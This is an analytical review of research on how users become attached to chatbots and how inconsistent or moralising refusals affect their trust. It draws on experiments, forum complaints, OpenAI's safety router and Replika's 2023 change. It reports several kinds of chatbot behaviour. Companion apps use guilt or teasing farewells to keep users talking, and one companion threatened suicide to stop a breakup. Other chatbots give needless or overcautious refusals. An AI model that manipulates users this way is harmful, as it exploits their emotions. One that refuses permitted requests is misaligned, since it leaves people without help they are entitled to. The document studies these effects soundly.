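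People therefore enjoyed the warm models less over time but found them increasingly hard to part from. They gradually came to like the cold models more. People who had talked to warm models also scored 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in the future. Among those who had only one conversation, the model's warmth made no such difference a month later.

Rating sadness takes little effort, so Kirk and colleagues also tested whether participants would spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end of the study. Forty-four percent did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8 percent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent at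 the other settings.

Participants reacted very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. For 45 percent, liking for the model and sadness at parting both increased, and for 18 percent both decreased. Another 14 percent liked the model more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23 percent became sadder to leave a model they liked less and less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who talk to a warm model about personal matters instead of a cold one about politics. Over the month, the model's warmth had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing.

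Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), and people found the warmest model less appealing and became less attached to it. The typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a λ of about 0.28. λ stayed the same in every reply, so participants at 0.5 had a chatbot that was fairly friendly all the time. The peak therefore doesn't show that people become more attached to a chatbot whose warmth comes and goes.

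The experiment's most important feature for the claim about refusals is that each chatbot's setting was fixed. No chatbot was designed to be affectionate one day and distant the next, and people still became sadder to part from theirs, so attachment to a chatbot does not require inconsistent warmth.

Inconsistency might still add to attachment. A fixed λ does not make every reply equally warm, because the model's words were still generated partly at random, and it may have refused some requests. Kirk and colleagues did not compare steady models with changeable ones. They also measured sadness at parting rather than worry about rejection, so the experiment provides little evidence about anxious attachment. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. This could reflect a bond formed earlier, since attachment tends to show when people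 face separation, but some participants may simply have been sorry that the study was ending.

The same method could test inconsistency directly. One group could get a model that switches between warm and cold settings at random, and another could get the same settings equally often but on days announced in advance. A group that always had a medium setting would not be an adequate comparison, because the effect of warmth is nonlinear and the average effect of the two extremes may differ from the effect of the medium setting.

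### Stopping, and staying without enjoyment

Most people do not seem to find companion chatbots hard to give up. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 Americans to chat with Replika or play the *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a question about whether they had continued. Fourteen (22 percent) had kept using Replika after the study, and 40 (62 percent) had kept playing the word games. Six were still using Replika when asked, and 26 were still playing.

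This is useful evidence because participants were assigned the companion at random. If daily conversation with a sympathetic chatbot were enough to get an ordinary adult hooked, more than six of the 65 should have been using it a month later. But people who seek out Replika may respond quite differently from people whom researchers pay to try it. The word games were also a tough comparison, since they are popular with millions of people and offer a new puzzle every day. The 40 people who kept playing them presumably did not turn to them for comfort, so continued use does not prove attachment.

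Other trials had mixed results. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They found that neither voice nor personal topics significantly affected emotional dependence. Guingrich and Graziano describe two smaller studies with opposite results. In one, 118 people talked to the social chatbot Mitsuku seven times and felt less drawn to it over time. In the other, 89 people who used newer chatbots for emotional conversations over five weeks became more attached to them, though not more dependent.

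Companies can also keep people talking to a chatbot without making them fond of it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, said goodbye to chatbots on six companion apps, 200 times on each. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints of something interesting to come to delay the user's departure, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this.

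De Freitas and colleagues then tested these tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. When the companion wished them a peaceful day, participants stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it said it wanted to "say one more thing" before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even when it described grabbing them by the arm, they stayed for 63 seconds.

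People stayed longer because they were curious or, with the pushier messages, because they were angry and wanted to answer back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra time. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again, and in three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and speak badly of it.

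A company that counted messages would have seen only rising engagement, and it could also mistake repeated requests after a refusal for engagement. The most effective farewell worked by withholding something, which lends some support to the idea that holding back keeps people talking. But in that farewell the chatbot promised that more was coming, which it doesn't do in most refusals. Partial compliance is closer to that farewell because it shows the user that the chatbot has more to give.

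These farewells also reverse the roles in the comparison with an inconsistent parent, because the chatbot acts like a clinging child and the user has to soothe it. De Freitas argues that this engages people's instinct to look after others, so leaving the app means both giving up a source of comfort and deserting someone who seems to need them. This might create a strong bond, but the chatbot's refusals would not be its cause.

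### Where the caregiver comparison fails

An infant depends on its caregiver for survival, so it benefits from clinging even to an unreliable one. An adult does not depend on a chatbot in this way, though losing one may hurt badly. Chatbots also cannot touch their users, which Yang and Oshio suggest may make attachment to them weaker.

An adult user can also leave by closing the app, opening another one or calling a friend. The puppies and monkeys that seemed to cling harder after mixed treatment were confined with the source of it. Leaving is easy for someone who uses a general assistant, but harder for someone whose companion chatbot has a name, a personality and two years of shared history with them.

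Adults come to a chatbot with expectations already formed, whereas a baby has to learn from a handful of people whether anyone will come when it cries. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of AI companions to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, the participants' views of it moved towards their views of their own companions. They may have carried their expectations over or noticed that chatbots are much alike. In either case, experience with one erratic chatbot would be only a small part of what an adult knows about whether others can be relied on. But a person who already expects rejection may see it in a single refusal.

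Finally, a company can tell an adult which subjects its chatbot will not discuss, whereas nobody can explain to a one-year-old that its mother is on the telephone. The adult can then see a refusal as a fact about the product. This only works if the rule is true and simple enough to state, which excludes refusals that depend on chance or on an oversensitive filter. Even users who understand a refusal may still be hurt by it. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, most participants did not believe that AI is conscious, yet almost half said goodbye to it.

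A romantic partner is a better comparison in all these respects. Adults can leave their partners, bring old expectations to them, and ask them for an explanation, and many still become anxious when a partner is affectionate one day and distant the next. But a partner's coldness usually means something, perhaps that they are losing interest or have met someone else, so it makes sense to watch them closely. When a chatbot refuses a request it granted the day before, the refusal reveals nothing about its feelings for the user, and a user who knows this has less reason to watch it closely.

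### Users with few alternatives

Some users cannot leave a chatbot as easily. A teenager with no one to confide in, or a widower who goes weeks without seeing anyone, may depend on it for comfort, though not for food. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 by the American non-profit Common Sense Media. It found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 13 percent used one daily. A third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with AI instead of a person. Some of these teenagers probably had no one else to talk to, although choosing AI over a person does not prove that.

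The product itself can make leaving harder, even though users can delete it. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and provoked arguments. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

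The evidence that vulnerable people respond more strongly to chatbots is fairly weak. Guingrich and Graziano classed 31 of their 78 Replika users as vulnerable because of loneliness, low self-esteem, mental health problems and similar signs. These participants reported no greater effect on their social lives than the other 47 did. The groups were small and the study lasted only three weeks, so it could easily have missed rare but serious cases.

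Having few alternatives would also explain why someone stays with an erratic chatbot, even if the erratic behaviour does not strengthen their attachment. An isolated person would presumably stay with a steady chatbot too. Inconsistent refusals would be more likely to distress such a person than to make them devoted, because someone with few alternatives cannot leave as most people would.

### Unpredictable machines and the appearance of a mind

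Unpredictability might strengthen attachment by making a chatbot seem to have a mind, even if users don't see it as a caregiver. People often speak of an unreliable car or printer as if it had a will of its own. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Adam Waytz, Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to attribute something like a mind to them. People who read descriptions of gadgets did the same for those described as unpredictable.

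According to Nicholas Epley's theory of anthropomorphism, as summarised by Hwang and colleagues, people attribute human qualities to things when ideas about humans come readily to mind, when they need to deal with the thing effectively, and when they lack human company. Someone who cannot predict a machine's behaviour has a practical reason to imagine what it wants. A lonely user facing a chatbot that refuses at random would meet all three conditions.

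If seeing a mind in the chatbot leads people to bond with it, inconsistent refusals could increase attachment after all. There is some evidence for this link. In the Replika trial, participants who wanted company more at the start saw more humanlike qualities in the chatbot (a correlation of .40), and those who saw more of these qualities reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends (.52). But these are correlations, and they concern social effects rather than attachment. Guingrich and Graziano also found that loneliness, as distinct from wanting company, did not predict how human the chatbot seemed.

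A chatbot can also seem conscious without being erratic. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, using a warm model at a fixed setting for a month raised people's ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points out of 100, compared with using a cold model. Fluent conversation already gives people many reasons to imagine a mind, so unpredictability may add less to that impression for a chatbot than for a printer.

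Seeing a mind in the chatbot may matter more for how people interpret a refusal than for how attached they become. A user who sees only a machine can put a refusal down to a fault or a rule, while one who credits it with a mind may take the same refusal as a decision about them, and an answer the next day as the chatbot changing its mind. That would make the user more anxious without strengthening the bond. Researchers could test this by varying how predictable the refusals are, then asking people how much of a mind the chatbot seems to have and why they think it refused.

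## What refusals do to trust

Psychologists who study trust in partners or machines treat predictability as part of it. On this view, inconsistent refusals lower that part of trust almost by definition, because they make a chatbot harder to predict. But people sometimes trust a partner whose reactions they can't predict, and they sometimes trust a consistent machine more than they should.

### Trust between partners

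The *Trust Scale*, a widely used questionnaire by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), divides trust in a partner into three parts. Predictability is the sense that the partner behaves consistently. Dependability is the belief that the partner is someone who keeps promises and tells the truth. Faith is confidence that the partner will go on caring and responding, even in situations the couple has never faced. Five of the questionnaire's 17 statements measure predictability, including "My partner behaves in a very consistent manner".

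Anyone who calls their partner unpredictable therefore automatically gets a lower trust score. But one of the statements about faith describes feeling comfortable telling the partner anything, even without knowing how they will react. A chatbot user could also have this kind of faith if they believed that the chatbot's erratic refusals were meant to protect them.

In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel recalls that faith was most closely linked to love and happiness in the original survey of couples, though he now considers that survey far too small. If the same holds for chatbots, users who can no longer predict a chatbot could still keep most of their faith that it is on their side.

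Rempel also distinguishes distrust, the confident expectation of being treated badly, from low trust, which is not knowing what to expect. Users learn to expect a refusal from a chatbot that always refuses to discuss grief, but one that refuses at random leaves them with low trust, which Rempel associates with suspicion and constant watchfulness.

The effect of one disappointment seems to depend on the level of trust before it. In a laboratory study that Rempel describes, 82 established couples discussed a difficult issue, then watched a recording of the discussion and rated each other's behaviour. Beforehand, some had recalled a time when their partner responded to their needs, and others a time when their partner let them down. Couples with high trust gave their most positive ratings after recalling a disappointment. Couples with medium trust who had recalled a good episode rated their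 partner's behaviour more favourably than a control group did, but were more suspicious of the motives behind it. Couples with low trust rated the behaviour worst, whatever they had recalled.

Dividing 82 couples by both trust and memory leaves about nine in each group, so the detailed results may not replicate. But the pattern suggests that a user with a long history of good experiences with a chatbot might not be bothered by a refusal, while one who already has doubts might be wary even of a helpful reply the next day.

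The couples with medium trust also criticised each other most openly. Those with the least trust were civil and kept their low opinions to themselves. People who complain on a forum about an erratic chatbot may therefore still have some hope for it, and those who trust it least may have left without posting.

Rempel and a student, Paul Miller, followed couples for two years and found that trust rose or fell mainly with how people explained their partner's bad behaviour, and less with how the conflict turned out. Chatbot users may also differ in how they explain a refusal. One might think the company is trying to protect vulnerable people, while another might think it is protecting itself from lawsuits.

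### Trust in machines

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is what the person does. Someone may trust an autopilot but not have time to switch it on, or may be so overworked that they use a machine they don't trust.

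Under this definition, users need little trust in a perfectly predictable machine. Lee and See note that trust matters less in stable organisations with clear procedures, because people there already know what will happen. If a chatbot told users exactly which requests it would refuse, they would need less trust in it, at least about refusals.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, so more trust isn't always better. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system too much, and it took them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them. Trust can also be more or less specific. The bereaved woman, for example, might trust the chatbot with her emails but not with her grief.

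### When steadiness makes people careless

A flight simulator experiment suggests that people notice more of a machine's failures when its reliability varies. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel while an automated system checked for malfunctions. The system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, for some people, and alternated between low and high reliability every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions their system missed.

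Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. In a second experiment, where watching for malfunctions was the only task, people noticed nearly all of them whether or not reliability varied. So constant reliability seems to make people careless when they have something else to do.

By analogy, a chatbot that sometimes refuses might remind users that it is fallible and stop them from believing everything it tells them, so their trust would be lower but better justified. But Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people caught, not how much they trusted the system. The system's reliability also changed on a regular schedule, whereas random refusals follow no schedule. And operators have to be watching to notice a malfunction, while chatbot users notice a refusal without looking for it. The analogy works only if refusals make people more careful about the answers they do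 get.

Staying watchful is part of a pilot's job, but a person who wants company in the evening gains nothing from having to watch for signs that the chatbot will refuse.

### Eighteen questions and a few refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how refusals affect users over a series of exchanges. In the study, 599 American adults read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each followed by a reply that appeared on the screen as if an AI system were typing it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies in advance, with roughly equal numbers of true and false answers. One group saw no refusals, while other groups saw two (11 percent of replies) or four (22 percent).

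The refusals came at random points. Half of the groups that received them saw only a statement that the system was unable to answer. The other half also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They liked true answers best, then false answers, then refusals, even though they recognised on average that the false answers were less accurate. An explanation made refusals more acceptable only when there were few of them:

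| Average satisfaction with a refusal | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 replies | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals in 18 replies | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant, and it was reliably smaller than the improvement from 1.23 to 1.91. People may lose patience with explanations as they see more refusals. But participants who saw two refusals read each reason once, and those who saw four read each reason twice, so the repetition may have annoyed them more than the number of refusals did. Real chatbots also tend to repeat stock phrases.

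Even 1.91 is a poor score. Averaged over all 18 replies, satisfaction was 3.21 in the group that saw two explained refusals and 3.38 in the group that saw none. Replacing two typical answers in the second group with refusals rated 1.91 would give

(16 × 3.38 + 2 × 1.91) / 18 ≈ 3.22

which is almost exactly what the first group reported. The refusals therefore seem to have disappointed people when they occurred without spoiling the other answers.

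At the end, participants rated the system overall on 13 items, covering trust, warmth, competence, usefulness and whether they would use it again. The average rating did not differ reliably between the groups. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which people found a system that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as one that always made a prediction.

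This is evidence against the idea that a few unpredictable refusals ruin a chatbot's reputation, but the study measured trust only roughly. Only three of the 13 items (trustworthy, believable and reliable) concerned trust. Answers to all 13 were so closely correlated that Nahar and colleagues combined them into one score, which could hide a small drop in trust. The false answers also gave every group a much better reason to doubt the chatbot than a few refusals did.

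People with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning they want definite answers and dislike uncertainty, did prefer the system that never refused. They rated it 0.41 points above the others on the five-point scale. Nahar and colleagues measured this trait with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". People who scored high were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so they stood to gain more than most from a system that refused when it was unsure. The study did not measure attachment, but if anxiously attached users find uncertainty equally hard to bear, an average over all users could hide their reaction as well.

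Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusals affect how people judge the remaining answers. Participants rated the accuracy of true answers about the same whether or not the system ever refused, and likewise for false answers. They also distinguished between the two equally well. This suggests that they neither became more sceptical, as the people in the flight simulator did, nor assumed that a system willing to admit ignorance must be fairly sure when it does answer.

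Nahar and colleagues rotated the refusals among the questions without regard to difficulty, and half of the remaining answers were still false, so users had no reason to take the refusals as a sign of care. Other research they cite suggests that advisers can seem more expert if their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. Refusals might have the same effect if users could see that the system was refusing the hard questions.

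The experiment leaves the main question about inconsistency open. The refusals were all versions of "I don't know", not judgements about safety. The typical participant finished in less than 17 minutes and had no time to form a bond. Participants could not ask a question twice, so none of them saw the system answer a question it had just refused. Every group that had refusals got them at random, so the experiment could not compare predictable refusals with unpredictable ones.

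### Refusals on moral grounds

Users seem to mind a refusal more when it involves a moral judgement. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same prompt and choose the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary answers won 36 percent of the time. Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as having no access to current prices, won 16 percent, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent. Ethical refusals won 4 percent of the time when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

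Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the product but hear an ethical refusal as a judgement of their intentions. This fits the research on couples, where trust depended on the motives people saw behind a partner's behaviour. But the two kinds of refusal also follow different requests, and people who ask for something illicit may be harder to please. Ethical refusals won 11 percent of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as harmful, and 7 percent when it had not. Seventy percent of the prompts that drew ethical refusals had not been flagged, and some of these were light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games.

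Longer ethical refusals did better, as did refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt. But Li and colleagues found that most refusals of harmful requests now give a moral reason, so recent models may be using the least welcome kind of refusal.

Choosing between two replies is different from trusting a chatbot. A person who sees only a refusal may not know that a better reply was possible, but someone who got a long answer on Monday does, and is likely to compare Tuesday's refusal with it. A refusal could therefore feel worse from an inconsistent chatbot than from one that had never answered.

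### Softer refusals

How a chatbot words a refusal also matters. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on technical limits and one on policy restrictions. People found brief refusals that gave no reason the most frustrating, and also less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else.

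*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of replies. Its 480 participants each rated eight exchanges, for a total of 3,840 ratings. They received innocent-sounding questions to ask, such as a request for classic jokes, along with a harmless or harmful motive to imagine. GPT-4o had written the replies beforehand. The averages below, on a scale from 1 to 7, combine the baseline for full answers with the estimated effect of each other style.

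| Reply | Satisfaction | Seemed open about what it would disclose | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| General information only | 4.11 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Explaining a refusal raised the rating for openness far more than the rating for satisfaction. Users evidently appreciate the explanation but still want what they asked for.

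The reply in the second row, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, is deliberately vague and doesn't disclose that the chatbot is withholding anything. A person who asks for jokes might be told that humour often relies on wordplay, but get no jokes. Participants rated this disguised refusal as slightly more open than an honest refusal with a reason, but they saw it only once. Someone who got jokes on Monday and a paragraph about humour on Tuesday would probably notice the evasion, and might then wonder what else the chatbot was holding back. A chatbot that says what it is leaving out, as intended under some newer refusal policies, avoids this risk.

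Zheng and colleagues also found that satisfaction depended above all on whether a reply matched the user's expectations. They asked participants whether the reply shared as much information as it should have, not whether they had predicted the reply, so this finding is not evidence that predictability improves satisfaction. A chatbot that always refuses to tell jokes is predictable but would still have scored badly. Participants also gave both ratings together, right after reading the reply, and the two were so closely correlated (.85) that they may largely reflect one reaction.

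### Whether inconsistency lowers trust

Most of this research compares refusals with answers, or some kinds of refusal with others, and shows that people dislike being refused. One way to separate the effect of unpredictability from the effect of refusal itself is to compare two chatbots that each refuse 20 percent of requests. The first refuses at random, while the second refuses all requests about medicines, which make up a fifth of what its users ask, and answers everything else.

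An experienced user of the first chatbot will be 80 percent confident of an answer to each request. An experienced user of the second will be certain of an answer to four requests in five and certain of a refusal to the fifth, so their confidence also averages 80 percent. Both users might well give the same number if a researcher asked how much they trusted their chatbot overall, but in Lee and See's terms, the second user's trust is more specific. That user can take questions about medicines to a pharmacist and rely on the chatbot for the rest, while the first user can't predict which questions the chatbot will refuse.

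How much this matters depends on what a refusal costs. If a good reply is worth g to the user, a refusal costs c, and the chance of a good reply is p, then asking is worthwhile when

p > c / (g + c)

A refusal delays a programmer by only a few seconds, so even an erratic chatbot is worth asking. But suppose that, for someone about to confide something painful, a refusal would hurt five times as much as a good conversation would help. Confiding would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a good reply exceeded five in six, or about 83 percent. The random chatbot's chance is lower, so that user would do better not to confide in it. The predictable chatbot is still worth talking to about anything except medicines.

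Inconsistent refusals should therefore make users less willing to rely on a chatbot mainly when they have something to lose. That would be a sensible response to an erratic product, not a misunderstanding for the company to correct. It is less clear that users would also lose faith in the chatbot's good intentions or think less of it in general. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment did neither, although they had little at stake.

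Timing may also matter. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which people were more tolerant of a system's errors if they had first seen it succeed. A chatbot that was reliable for months before it became erratic might keep its users' trust longer than one that was erratic from the first day, even if both eventually refused at the same rate.

Researchers could measure these effects separately. Before each request, they could ask people how likely the chatbot is to answer, and the accuracy of those predictions would show how well people understood it. They could then record which requests people took elsewhere and ask whether people believed the chatbot's makers cared about their interests. A single question about trust would combine these effects, so a user who had stopped confiding in the chatbot but still used it for recipes might give it a high score.

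## When warmth is withdrawn

Participants in the trust experiments had no history with the chatbot that refused them. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night has more to lose, and companies have made chatbots colder towards many such people, sometimes for a single reply and sometimes permanently. These cases resemble the bereaved woman's situation more closely than research on infants or slot machines does, but they were not experiments on unpredictability, and most of the evidence comes from people who chose to talk about a bad experience.

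### A refusal in distress

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to judge refusals that had appeared in news reports and Reddit posts. The participants rated the psychological impact on a seven-point scale from "extremely harmful" to "extremely helpful". Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced such a refusal themselves, so most ratings were judgements of what had happened to someone else.

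Professionals gave slightly more favourable ratings (4.07 on average) than users (3.64). Together, the two groups rated the effect at 3.49 over the first few hours and 4.07 over the following days, weeks or months. Nobody followed up the people in the stories, so the long-term rating is a guess about how they fared. The gaps are also small compared with the spread of the answers, which had a standard deviation of 1.92 among users. People mostly post about refusals that upset them, which probably lowered all the ratings.

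Tang and colleagues then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One man said he felt angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped talking to him, as if he "was losing a friend". He later decided that it had been right to send him for help, and mentioned that he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user had been refused help by a chatbot during an online quarrel. This user also came to see the chatbot as a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. People may find a refusal easier to forgive when they can get help elsewhere.

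A refusal could also make users more guarded. When one man remarked that a single drink now makes him tired, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. He no longer felt that it was on his side, and he began to worry about what would happen to the information he had shared. One of the professionals described a similar reaction in some clients, who resolve to tell her nothing more after she has to report a risk of suicide. She can try to repair the relationship, but she doubted that an AI could. Attachment research predicts that people will hide their troubles when a caregiver reliably rebuffs them, whereas inconsistent care will make them plead more loudly.

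One woman had felt ashamed after blunt refusals but came to prefer them to gentle changes of subject, because she could tell that something she had said had set off the safety system. When the chatbot gently changed the subject, the refusal blended into its usual voice and she had to work out what was going on. She thought newer users might find the gentle refusals easier to take.

Another user took the same questions to Gemini. None of the users quoted by Tang and colleagues describes growing fonder of a chatbot because it refused them.

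Ni and Yang use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm a chatbot causes by cutting off an emotional conversation for safety reasons, especially without any transition. They draw an analogy with psychotherapy, where ending treatment suddenly counts as abandonment. As an example, they cite an anonymous post on the social network RedNote by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted.

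Ni and Yang present this as a framework for others to test, so nobody yet knows how common or severe the harm is. Measuring it would require comparing people who were refused with equally distressed people who got an answer, because someone who writes to a chatbot in despair may feel worse an hour later whatever it replies. Ni and Yang also expect users to become ambivalent, trust the chatbot less or stop using it, so even if the harm proves real and common, it would not show that refusals strengthen attachment.

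### Exclusion by a computer

Some of the hurt may not depend on a relationship. Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson tested this in *How Low Can You Go?* (2004), using an on-screen game of catch between a participant and two other players. Some participants got a fair share of the throws, while others got a few at the start and then none. The excluded participants reported a lower sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence, and it made little difference whether they believed they were playing with people or with a computer. In a second experiment, exclusion still hurt when participants knew that the other players were following a script.

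A refusal may therefore hurt even when the user knows it is automatic. But these participants felt worse after a few minutes with players they had no reason to care about, so hurt feelings are poor evidence of a bond. The players also stopped throwing them the ball and never resumed, so the hurt didn't depend on alternating between including and ignoring them.

### OpenAI's safety router

The closest real case to warmth that comes and goes began in September 2025. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. In the passage Reece (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI gives "signs of acute distress" as an example and says the rule would apply whichever model the user had chosen. Reece welcomed the change and regretted only that it had not come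 sooner.

By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system, and users of GPT-4o were complaining. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that ChatGPT might switch models mid-conversation when users raised "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the system decided separately for each message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that emotional topics cover much more than acute distress.

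A user could thus get an affectionate reply from GPT-4o, a more guarded one from another model, and then GPT-4o again, all in the same conversation. Because the system checked every message, a long conversation would probably include a switch even if switches were rare. For example, if the system redirected 3 percent of emotional messages (an invented figure) and each decision were independent, a conversation with 30 such messages would have about a 60 percent chance of at least one switch. OpenAI does not appear to have published the real rate.

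Users objected mostly to the secrecy and the loss of control. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted one who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers", and reported that users could not turn the system off. A subscriber who posted *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* on OpenAI's forum found that ChatGPT would no longer comment on their appearance in a photo. OpenAI's support staff blamed the routing test, but the subscriber suspected a bug. The Decoder also reported complaints from neurodivergent users who relied on ChatGPT's stability to organise their thoughts, and who found it harder to use now that it blocked more content and gave overcautious replies.

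These complaints fit the prediction that unpredictable treatment lowers trust, but they don't show stronger attachment. Paying customers might say much the same about any company that quietly replaced the product they had chosen. A routed reply also wasn't necessarily a refusal. The second model might answer fully and kindly but in an unfamiliar tone, so users could lose the kind of warmth they were used to without being refused anything.

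How reliably the router reacted to distress also matters. If it rerouted nearly every sad message, it would resemble a parent who always rebuffs requests for comfort, but if it rerouted some and not others that looked the same to the user, it would resemble the inconsistent parent. Users' complaints can't show which it did, because people rarely post about the messages that weren't rerouted.

OpenAI has since changed much of this:

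- At some point it began to label routed replies. A contributor to *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quoted help text about a note that reads "Used GPT-5" and gives the reason.
- On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model to handle distress better itself. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped, and unsatisfactory replies fell by 65 to 80 percent.
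- Also in October, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described a change in which model received the sensitive parts of some conversations.
- On 13 February 2026, according to its release notes, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This ended the particular switch that had upset GPT-4o's users.

Other sources of variation remain. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists "unhealthy emotional attachment to the model" among the signs the company trains ChatGPT to respond to, so a declaration of love may get a more reserved reply than a request for a recipe. In rare, high-risk cases, ChatGPT can also use "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that are kept for a limited time and could help it recognise danger that a single message would not reveal. But a user who doesn't know about the note may not understand why a message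 that got a relaxed answer last month gets a cautious one now.

OpenAI could use its own records to study how these switches affect users. A router of this kind presumably scores each message and redirects those above some threshold. Messages just above and just below the threshold should be nearly alike, so if their senders behaved differently afterwards, the switch would be the likely cause. The company could check whether redirected users came back sooner, wrote less about their feelings, or left. This comparison would measure the effect of a single switch. To isolate the effect of unpredictability, the company would have to compare users who were switched equally often but differed in how well they could predict it.

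### Replika and GPT-4o

Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023 was blunter. The Italian regulator had given Luka, the company that makes Replika, 20 days to comply with its demands or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of revenue. Luka made the change in every country, without warning. Companions that had flirted back now said "let's change the subject", and users didn't know why or for how long. On one Reddit forum, moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

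De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day beforehand to 141 a day in the rest of February, while positive posts rose from about 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points on average. It fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the reaction.

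In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 120 Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other product, but to be just as disappointed by losing their favourite app (75 on a 100-point scale for each). This suggests that mourning is more than disappointment with a product, though these are predictions by people keen enough to answer a survey on Replika's own forums.

The later study of Replika and ChatGPT forums, which Boles described, found that negative posts also rose after ChatGPT switched to GPT-5. Counting only posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20 percent on the Replika forums and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers did not assess anyone clinically.

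The reaction was stronger on the Replika forums, but the two changes differed in several ways. Replika is sold as a companion, and its change came without notice and limited intimacy. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, and most people use ChatGPT for purposes other than companionship.

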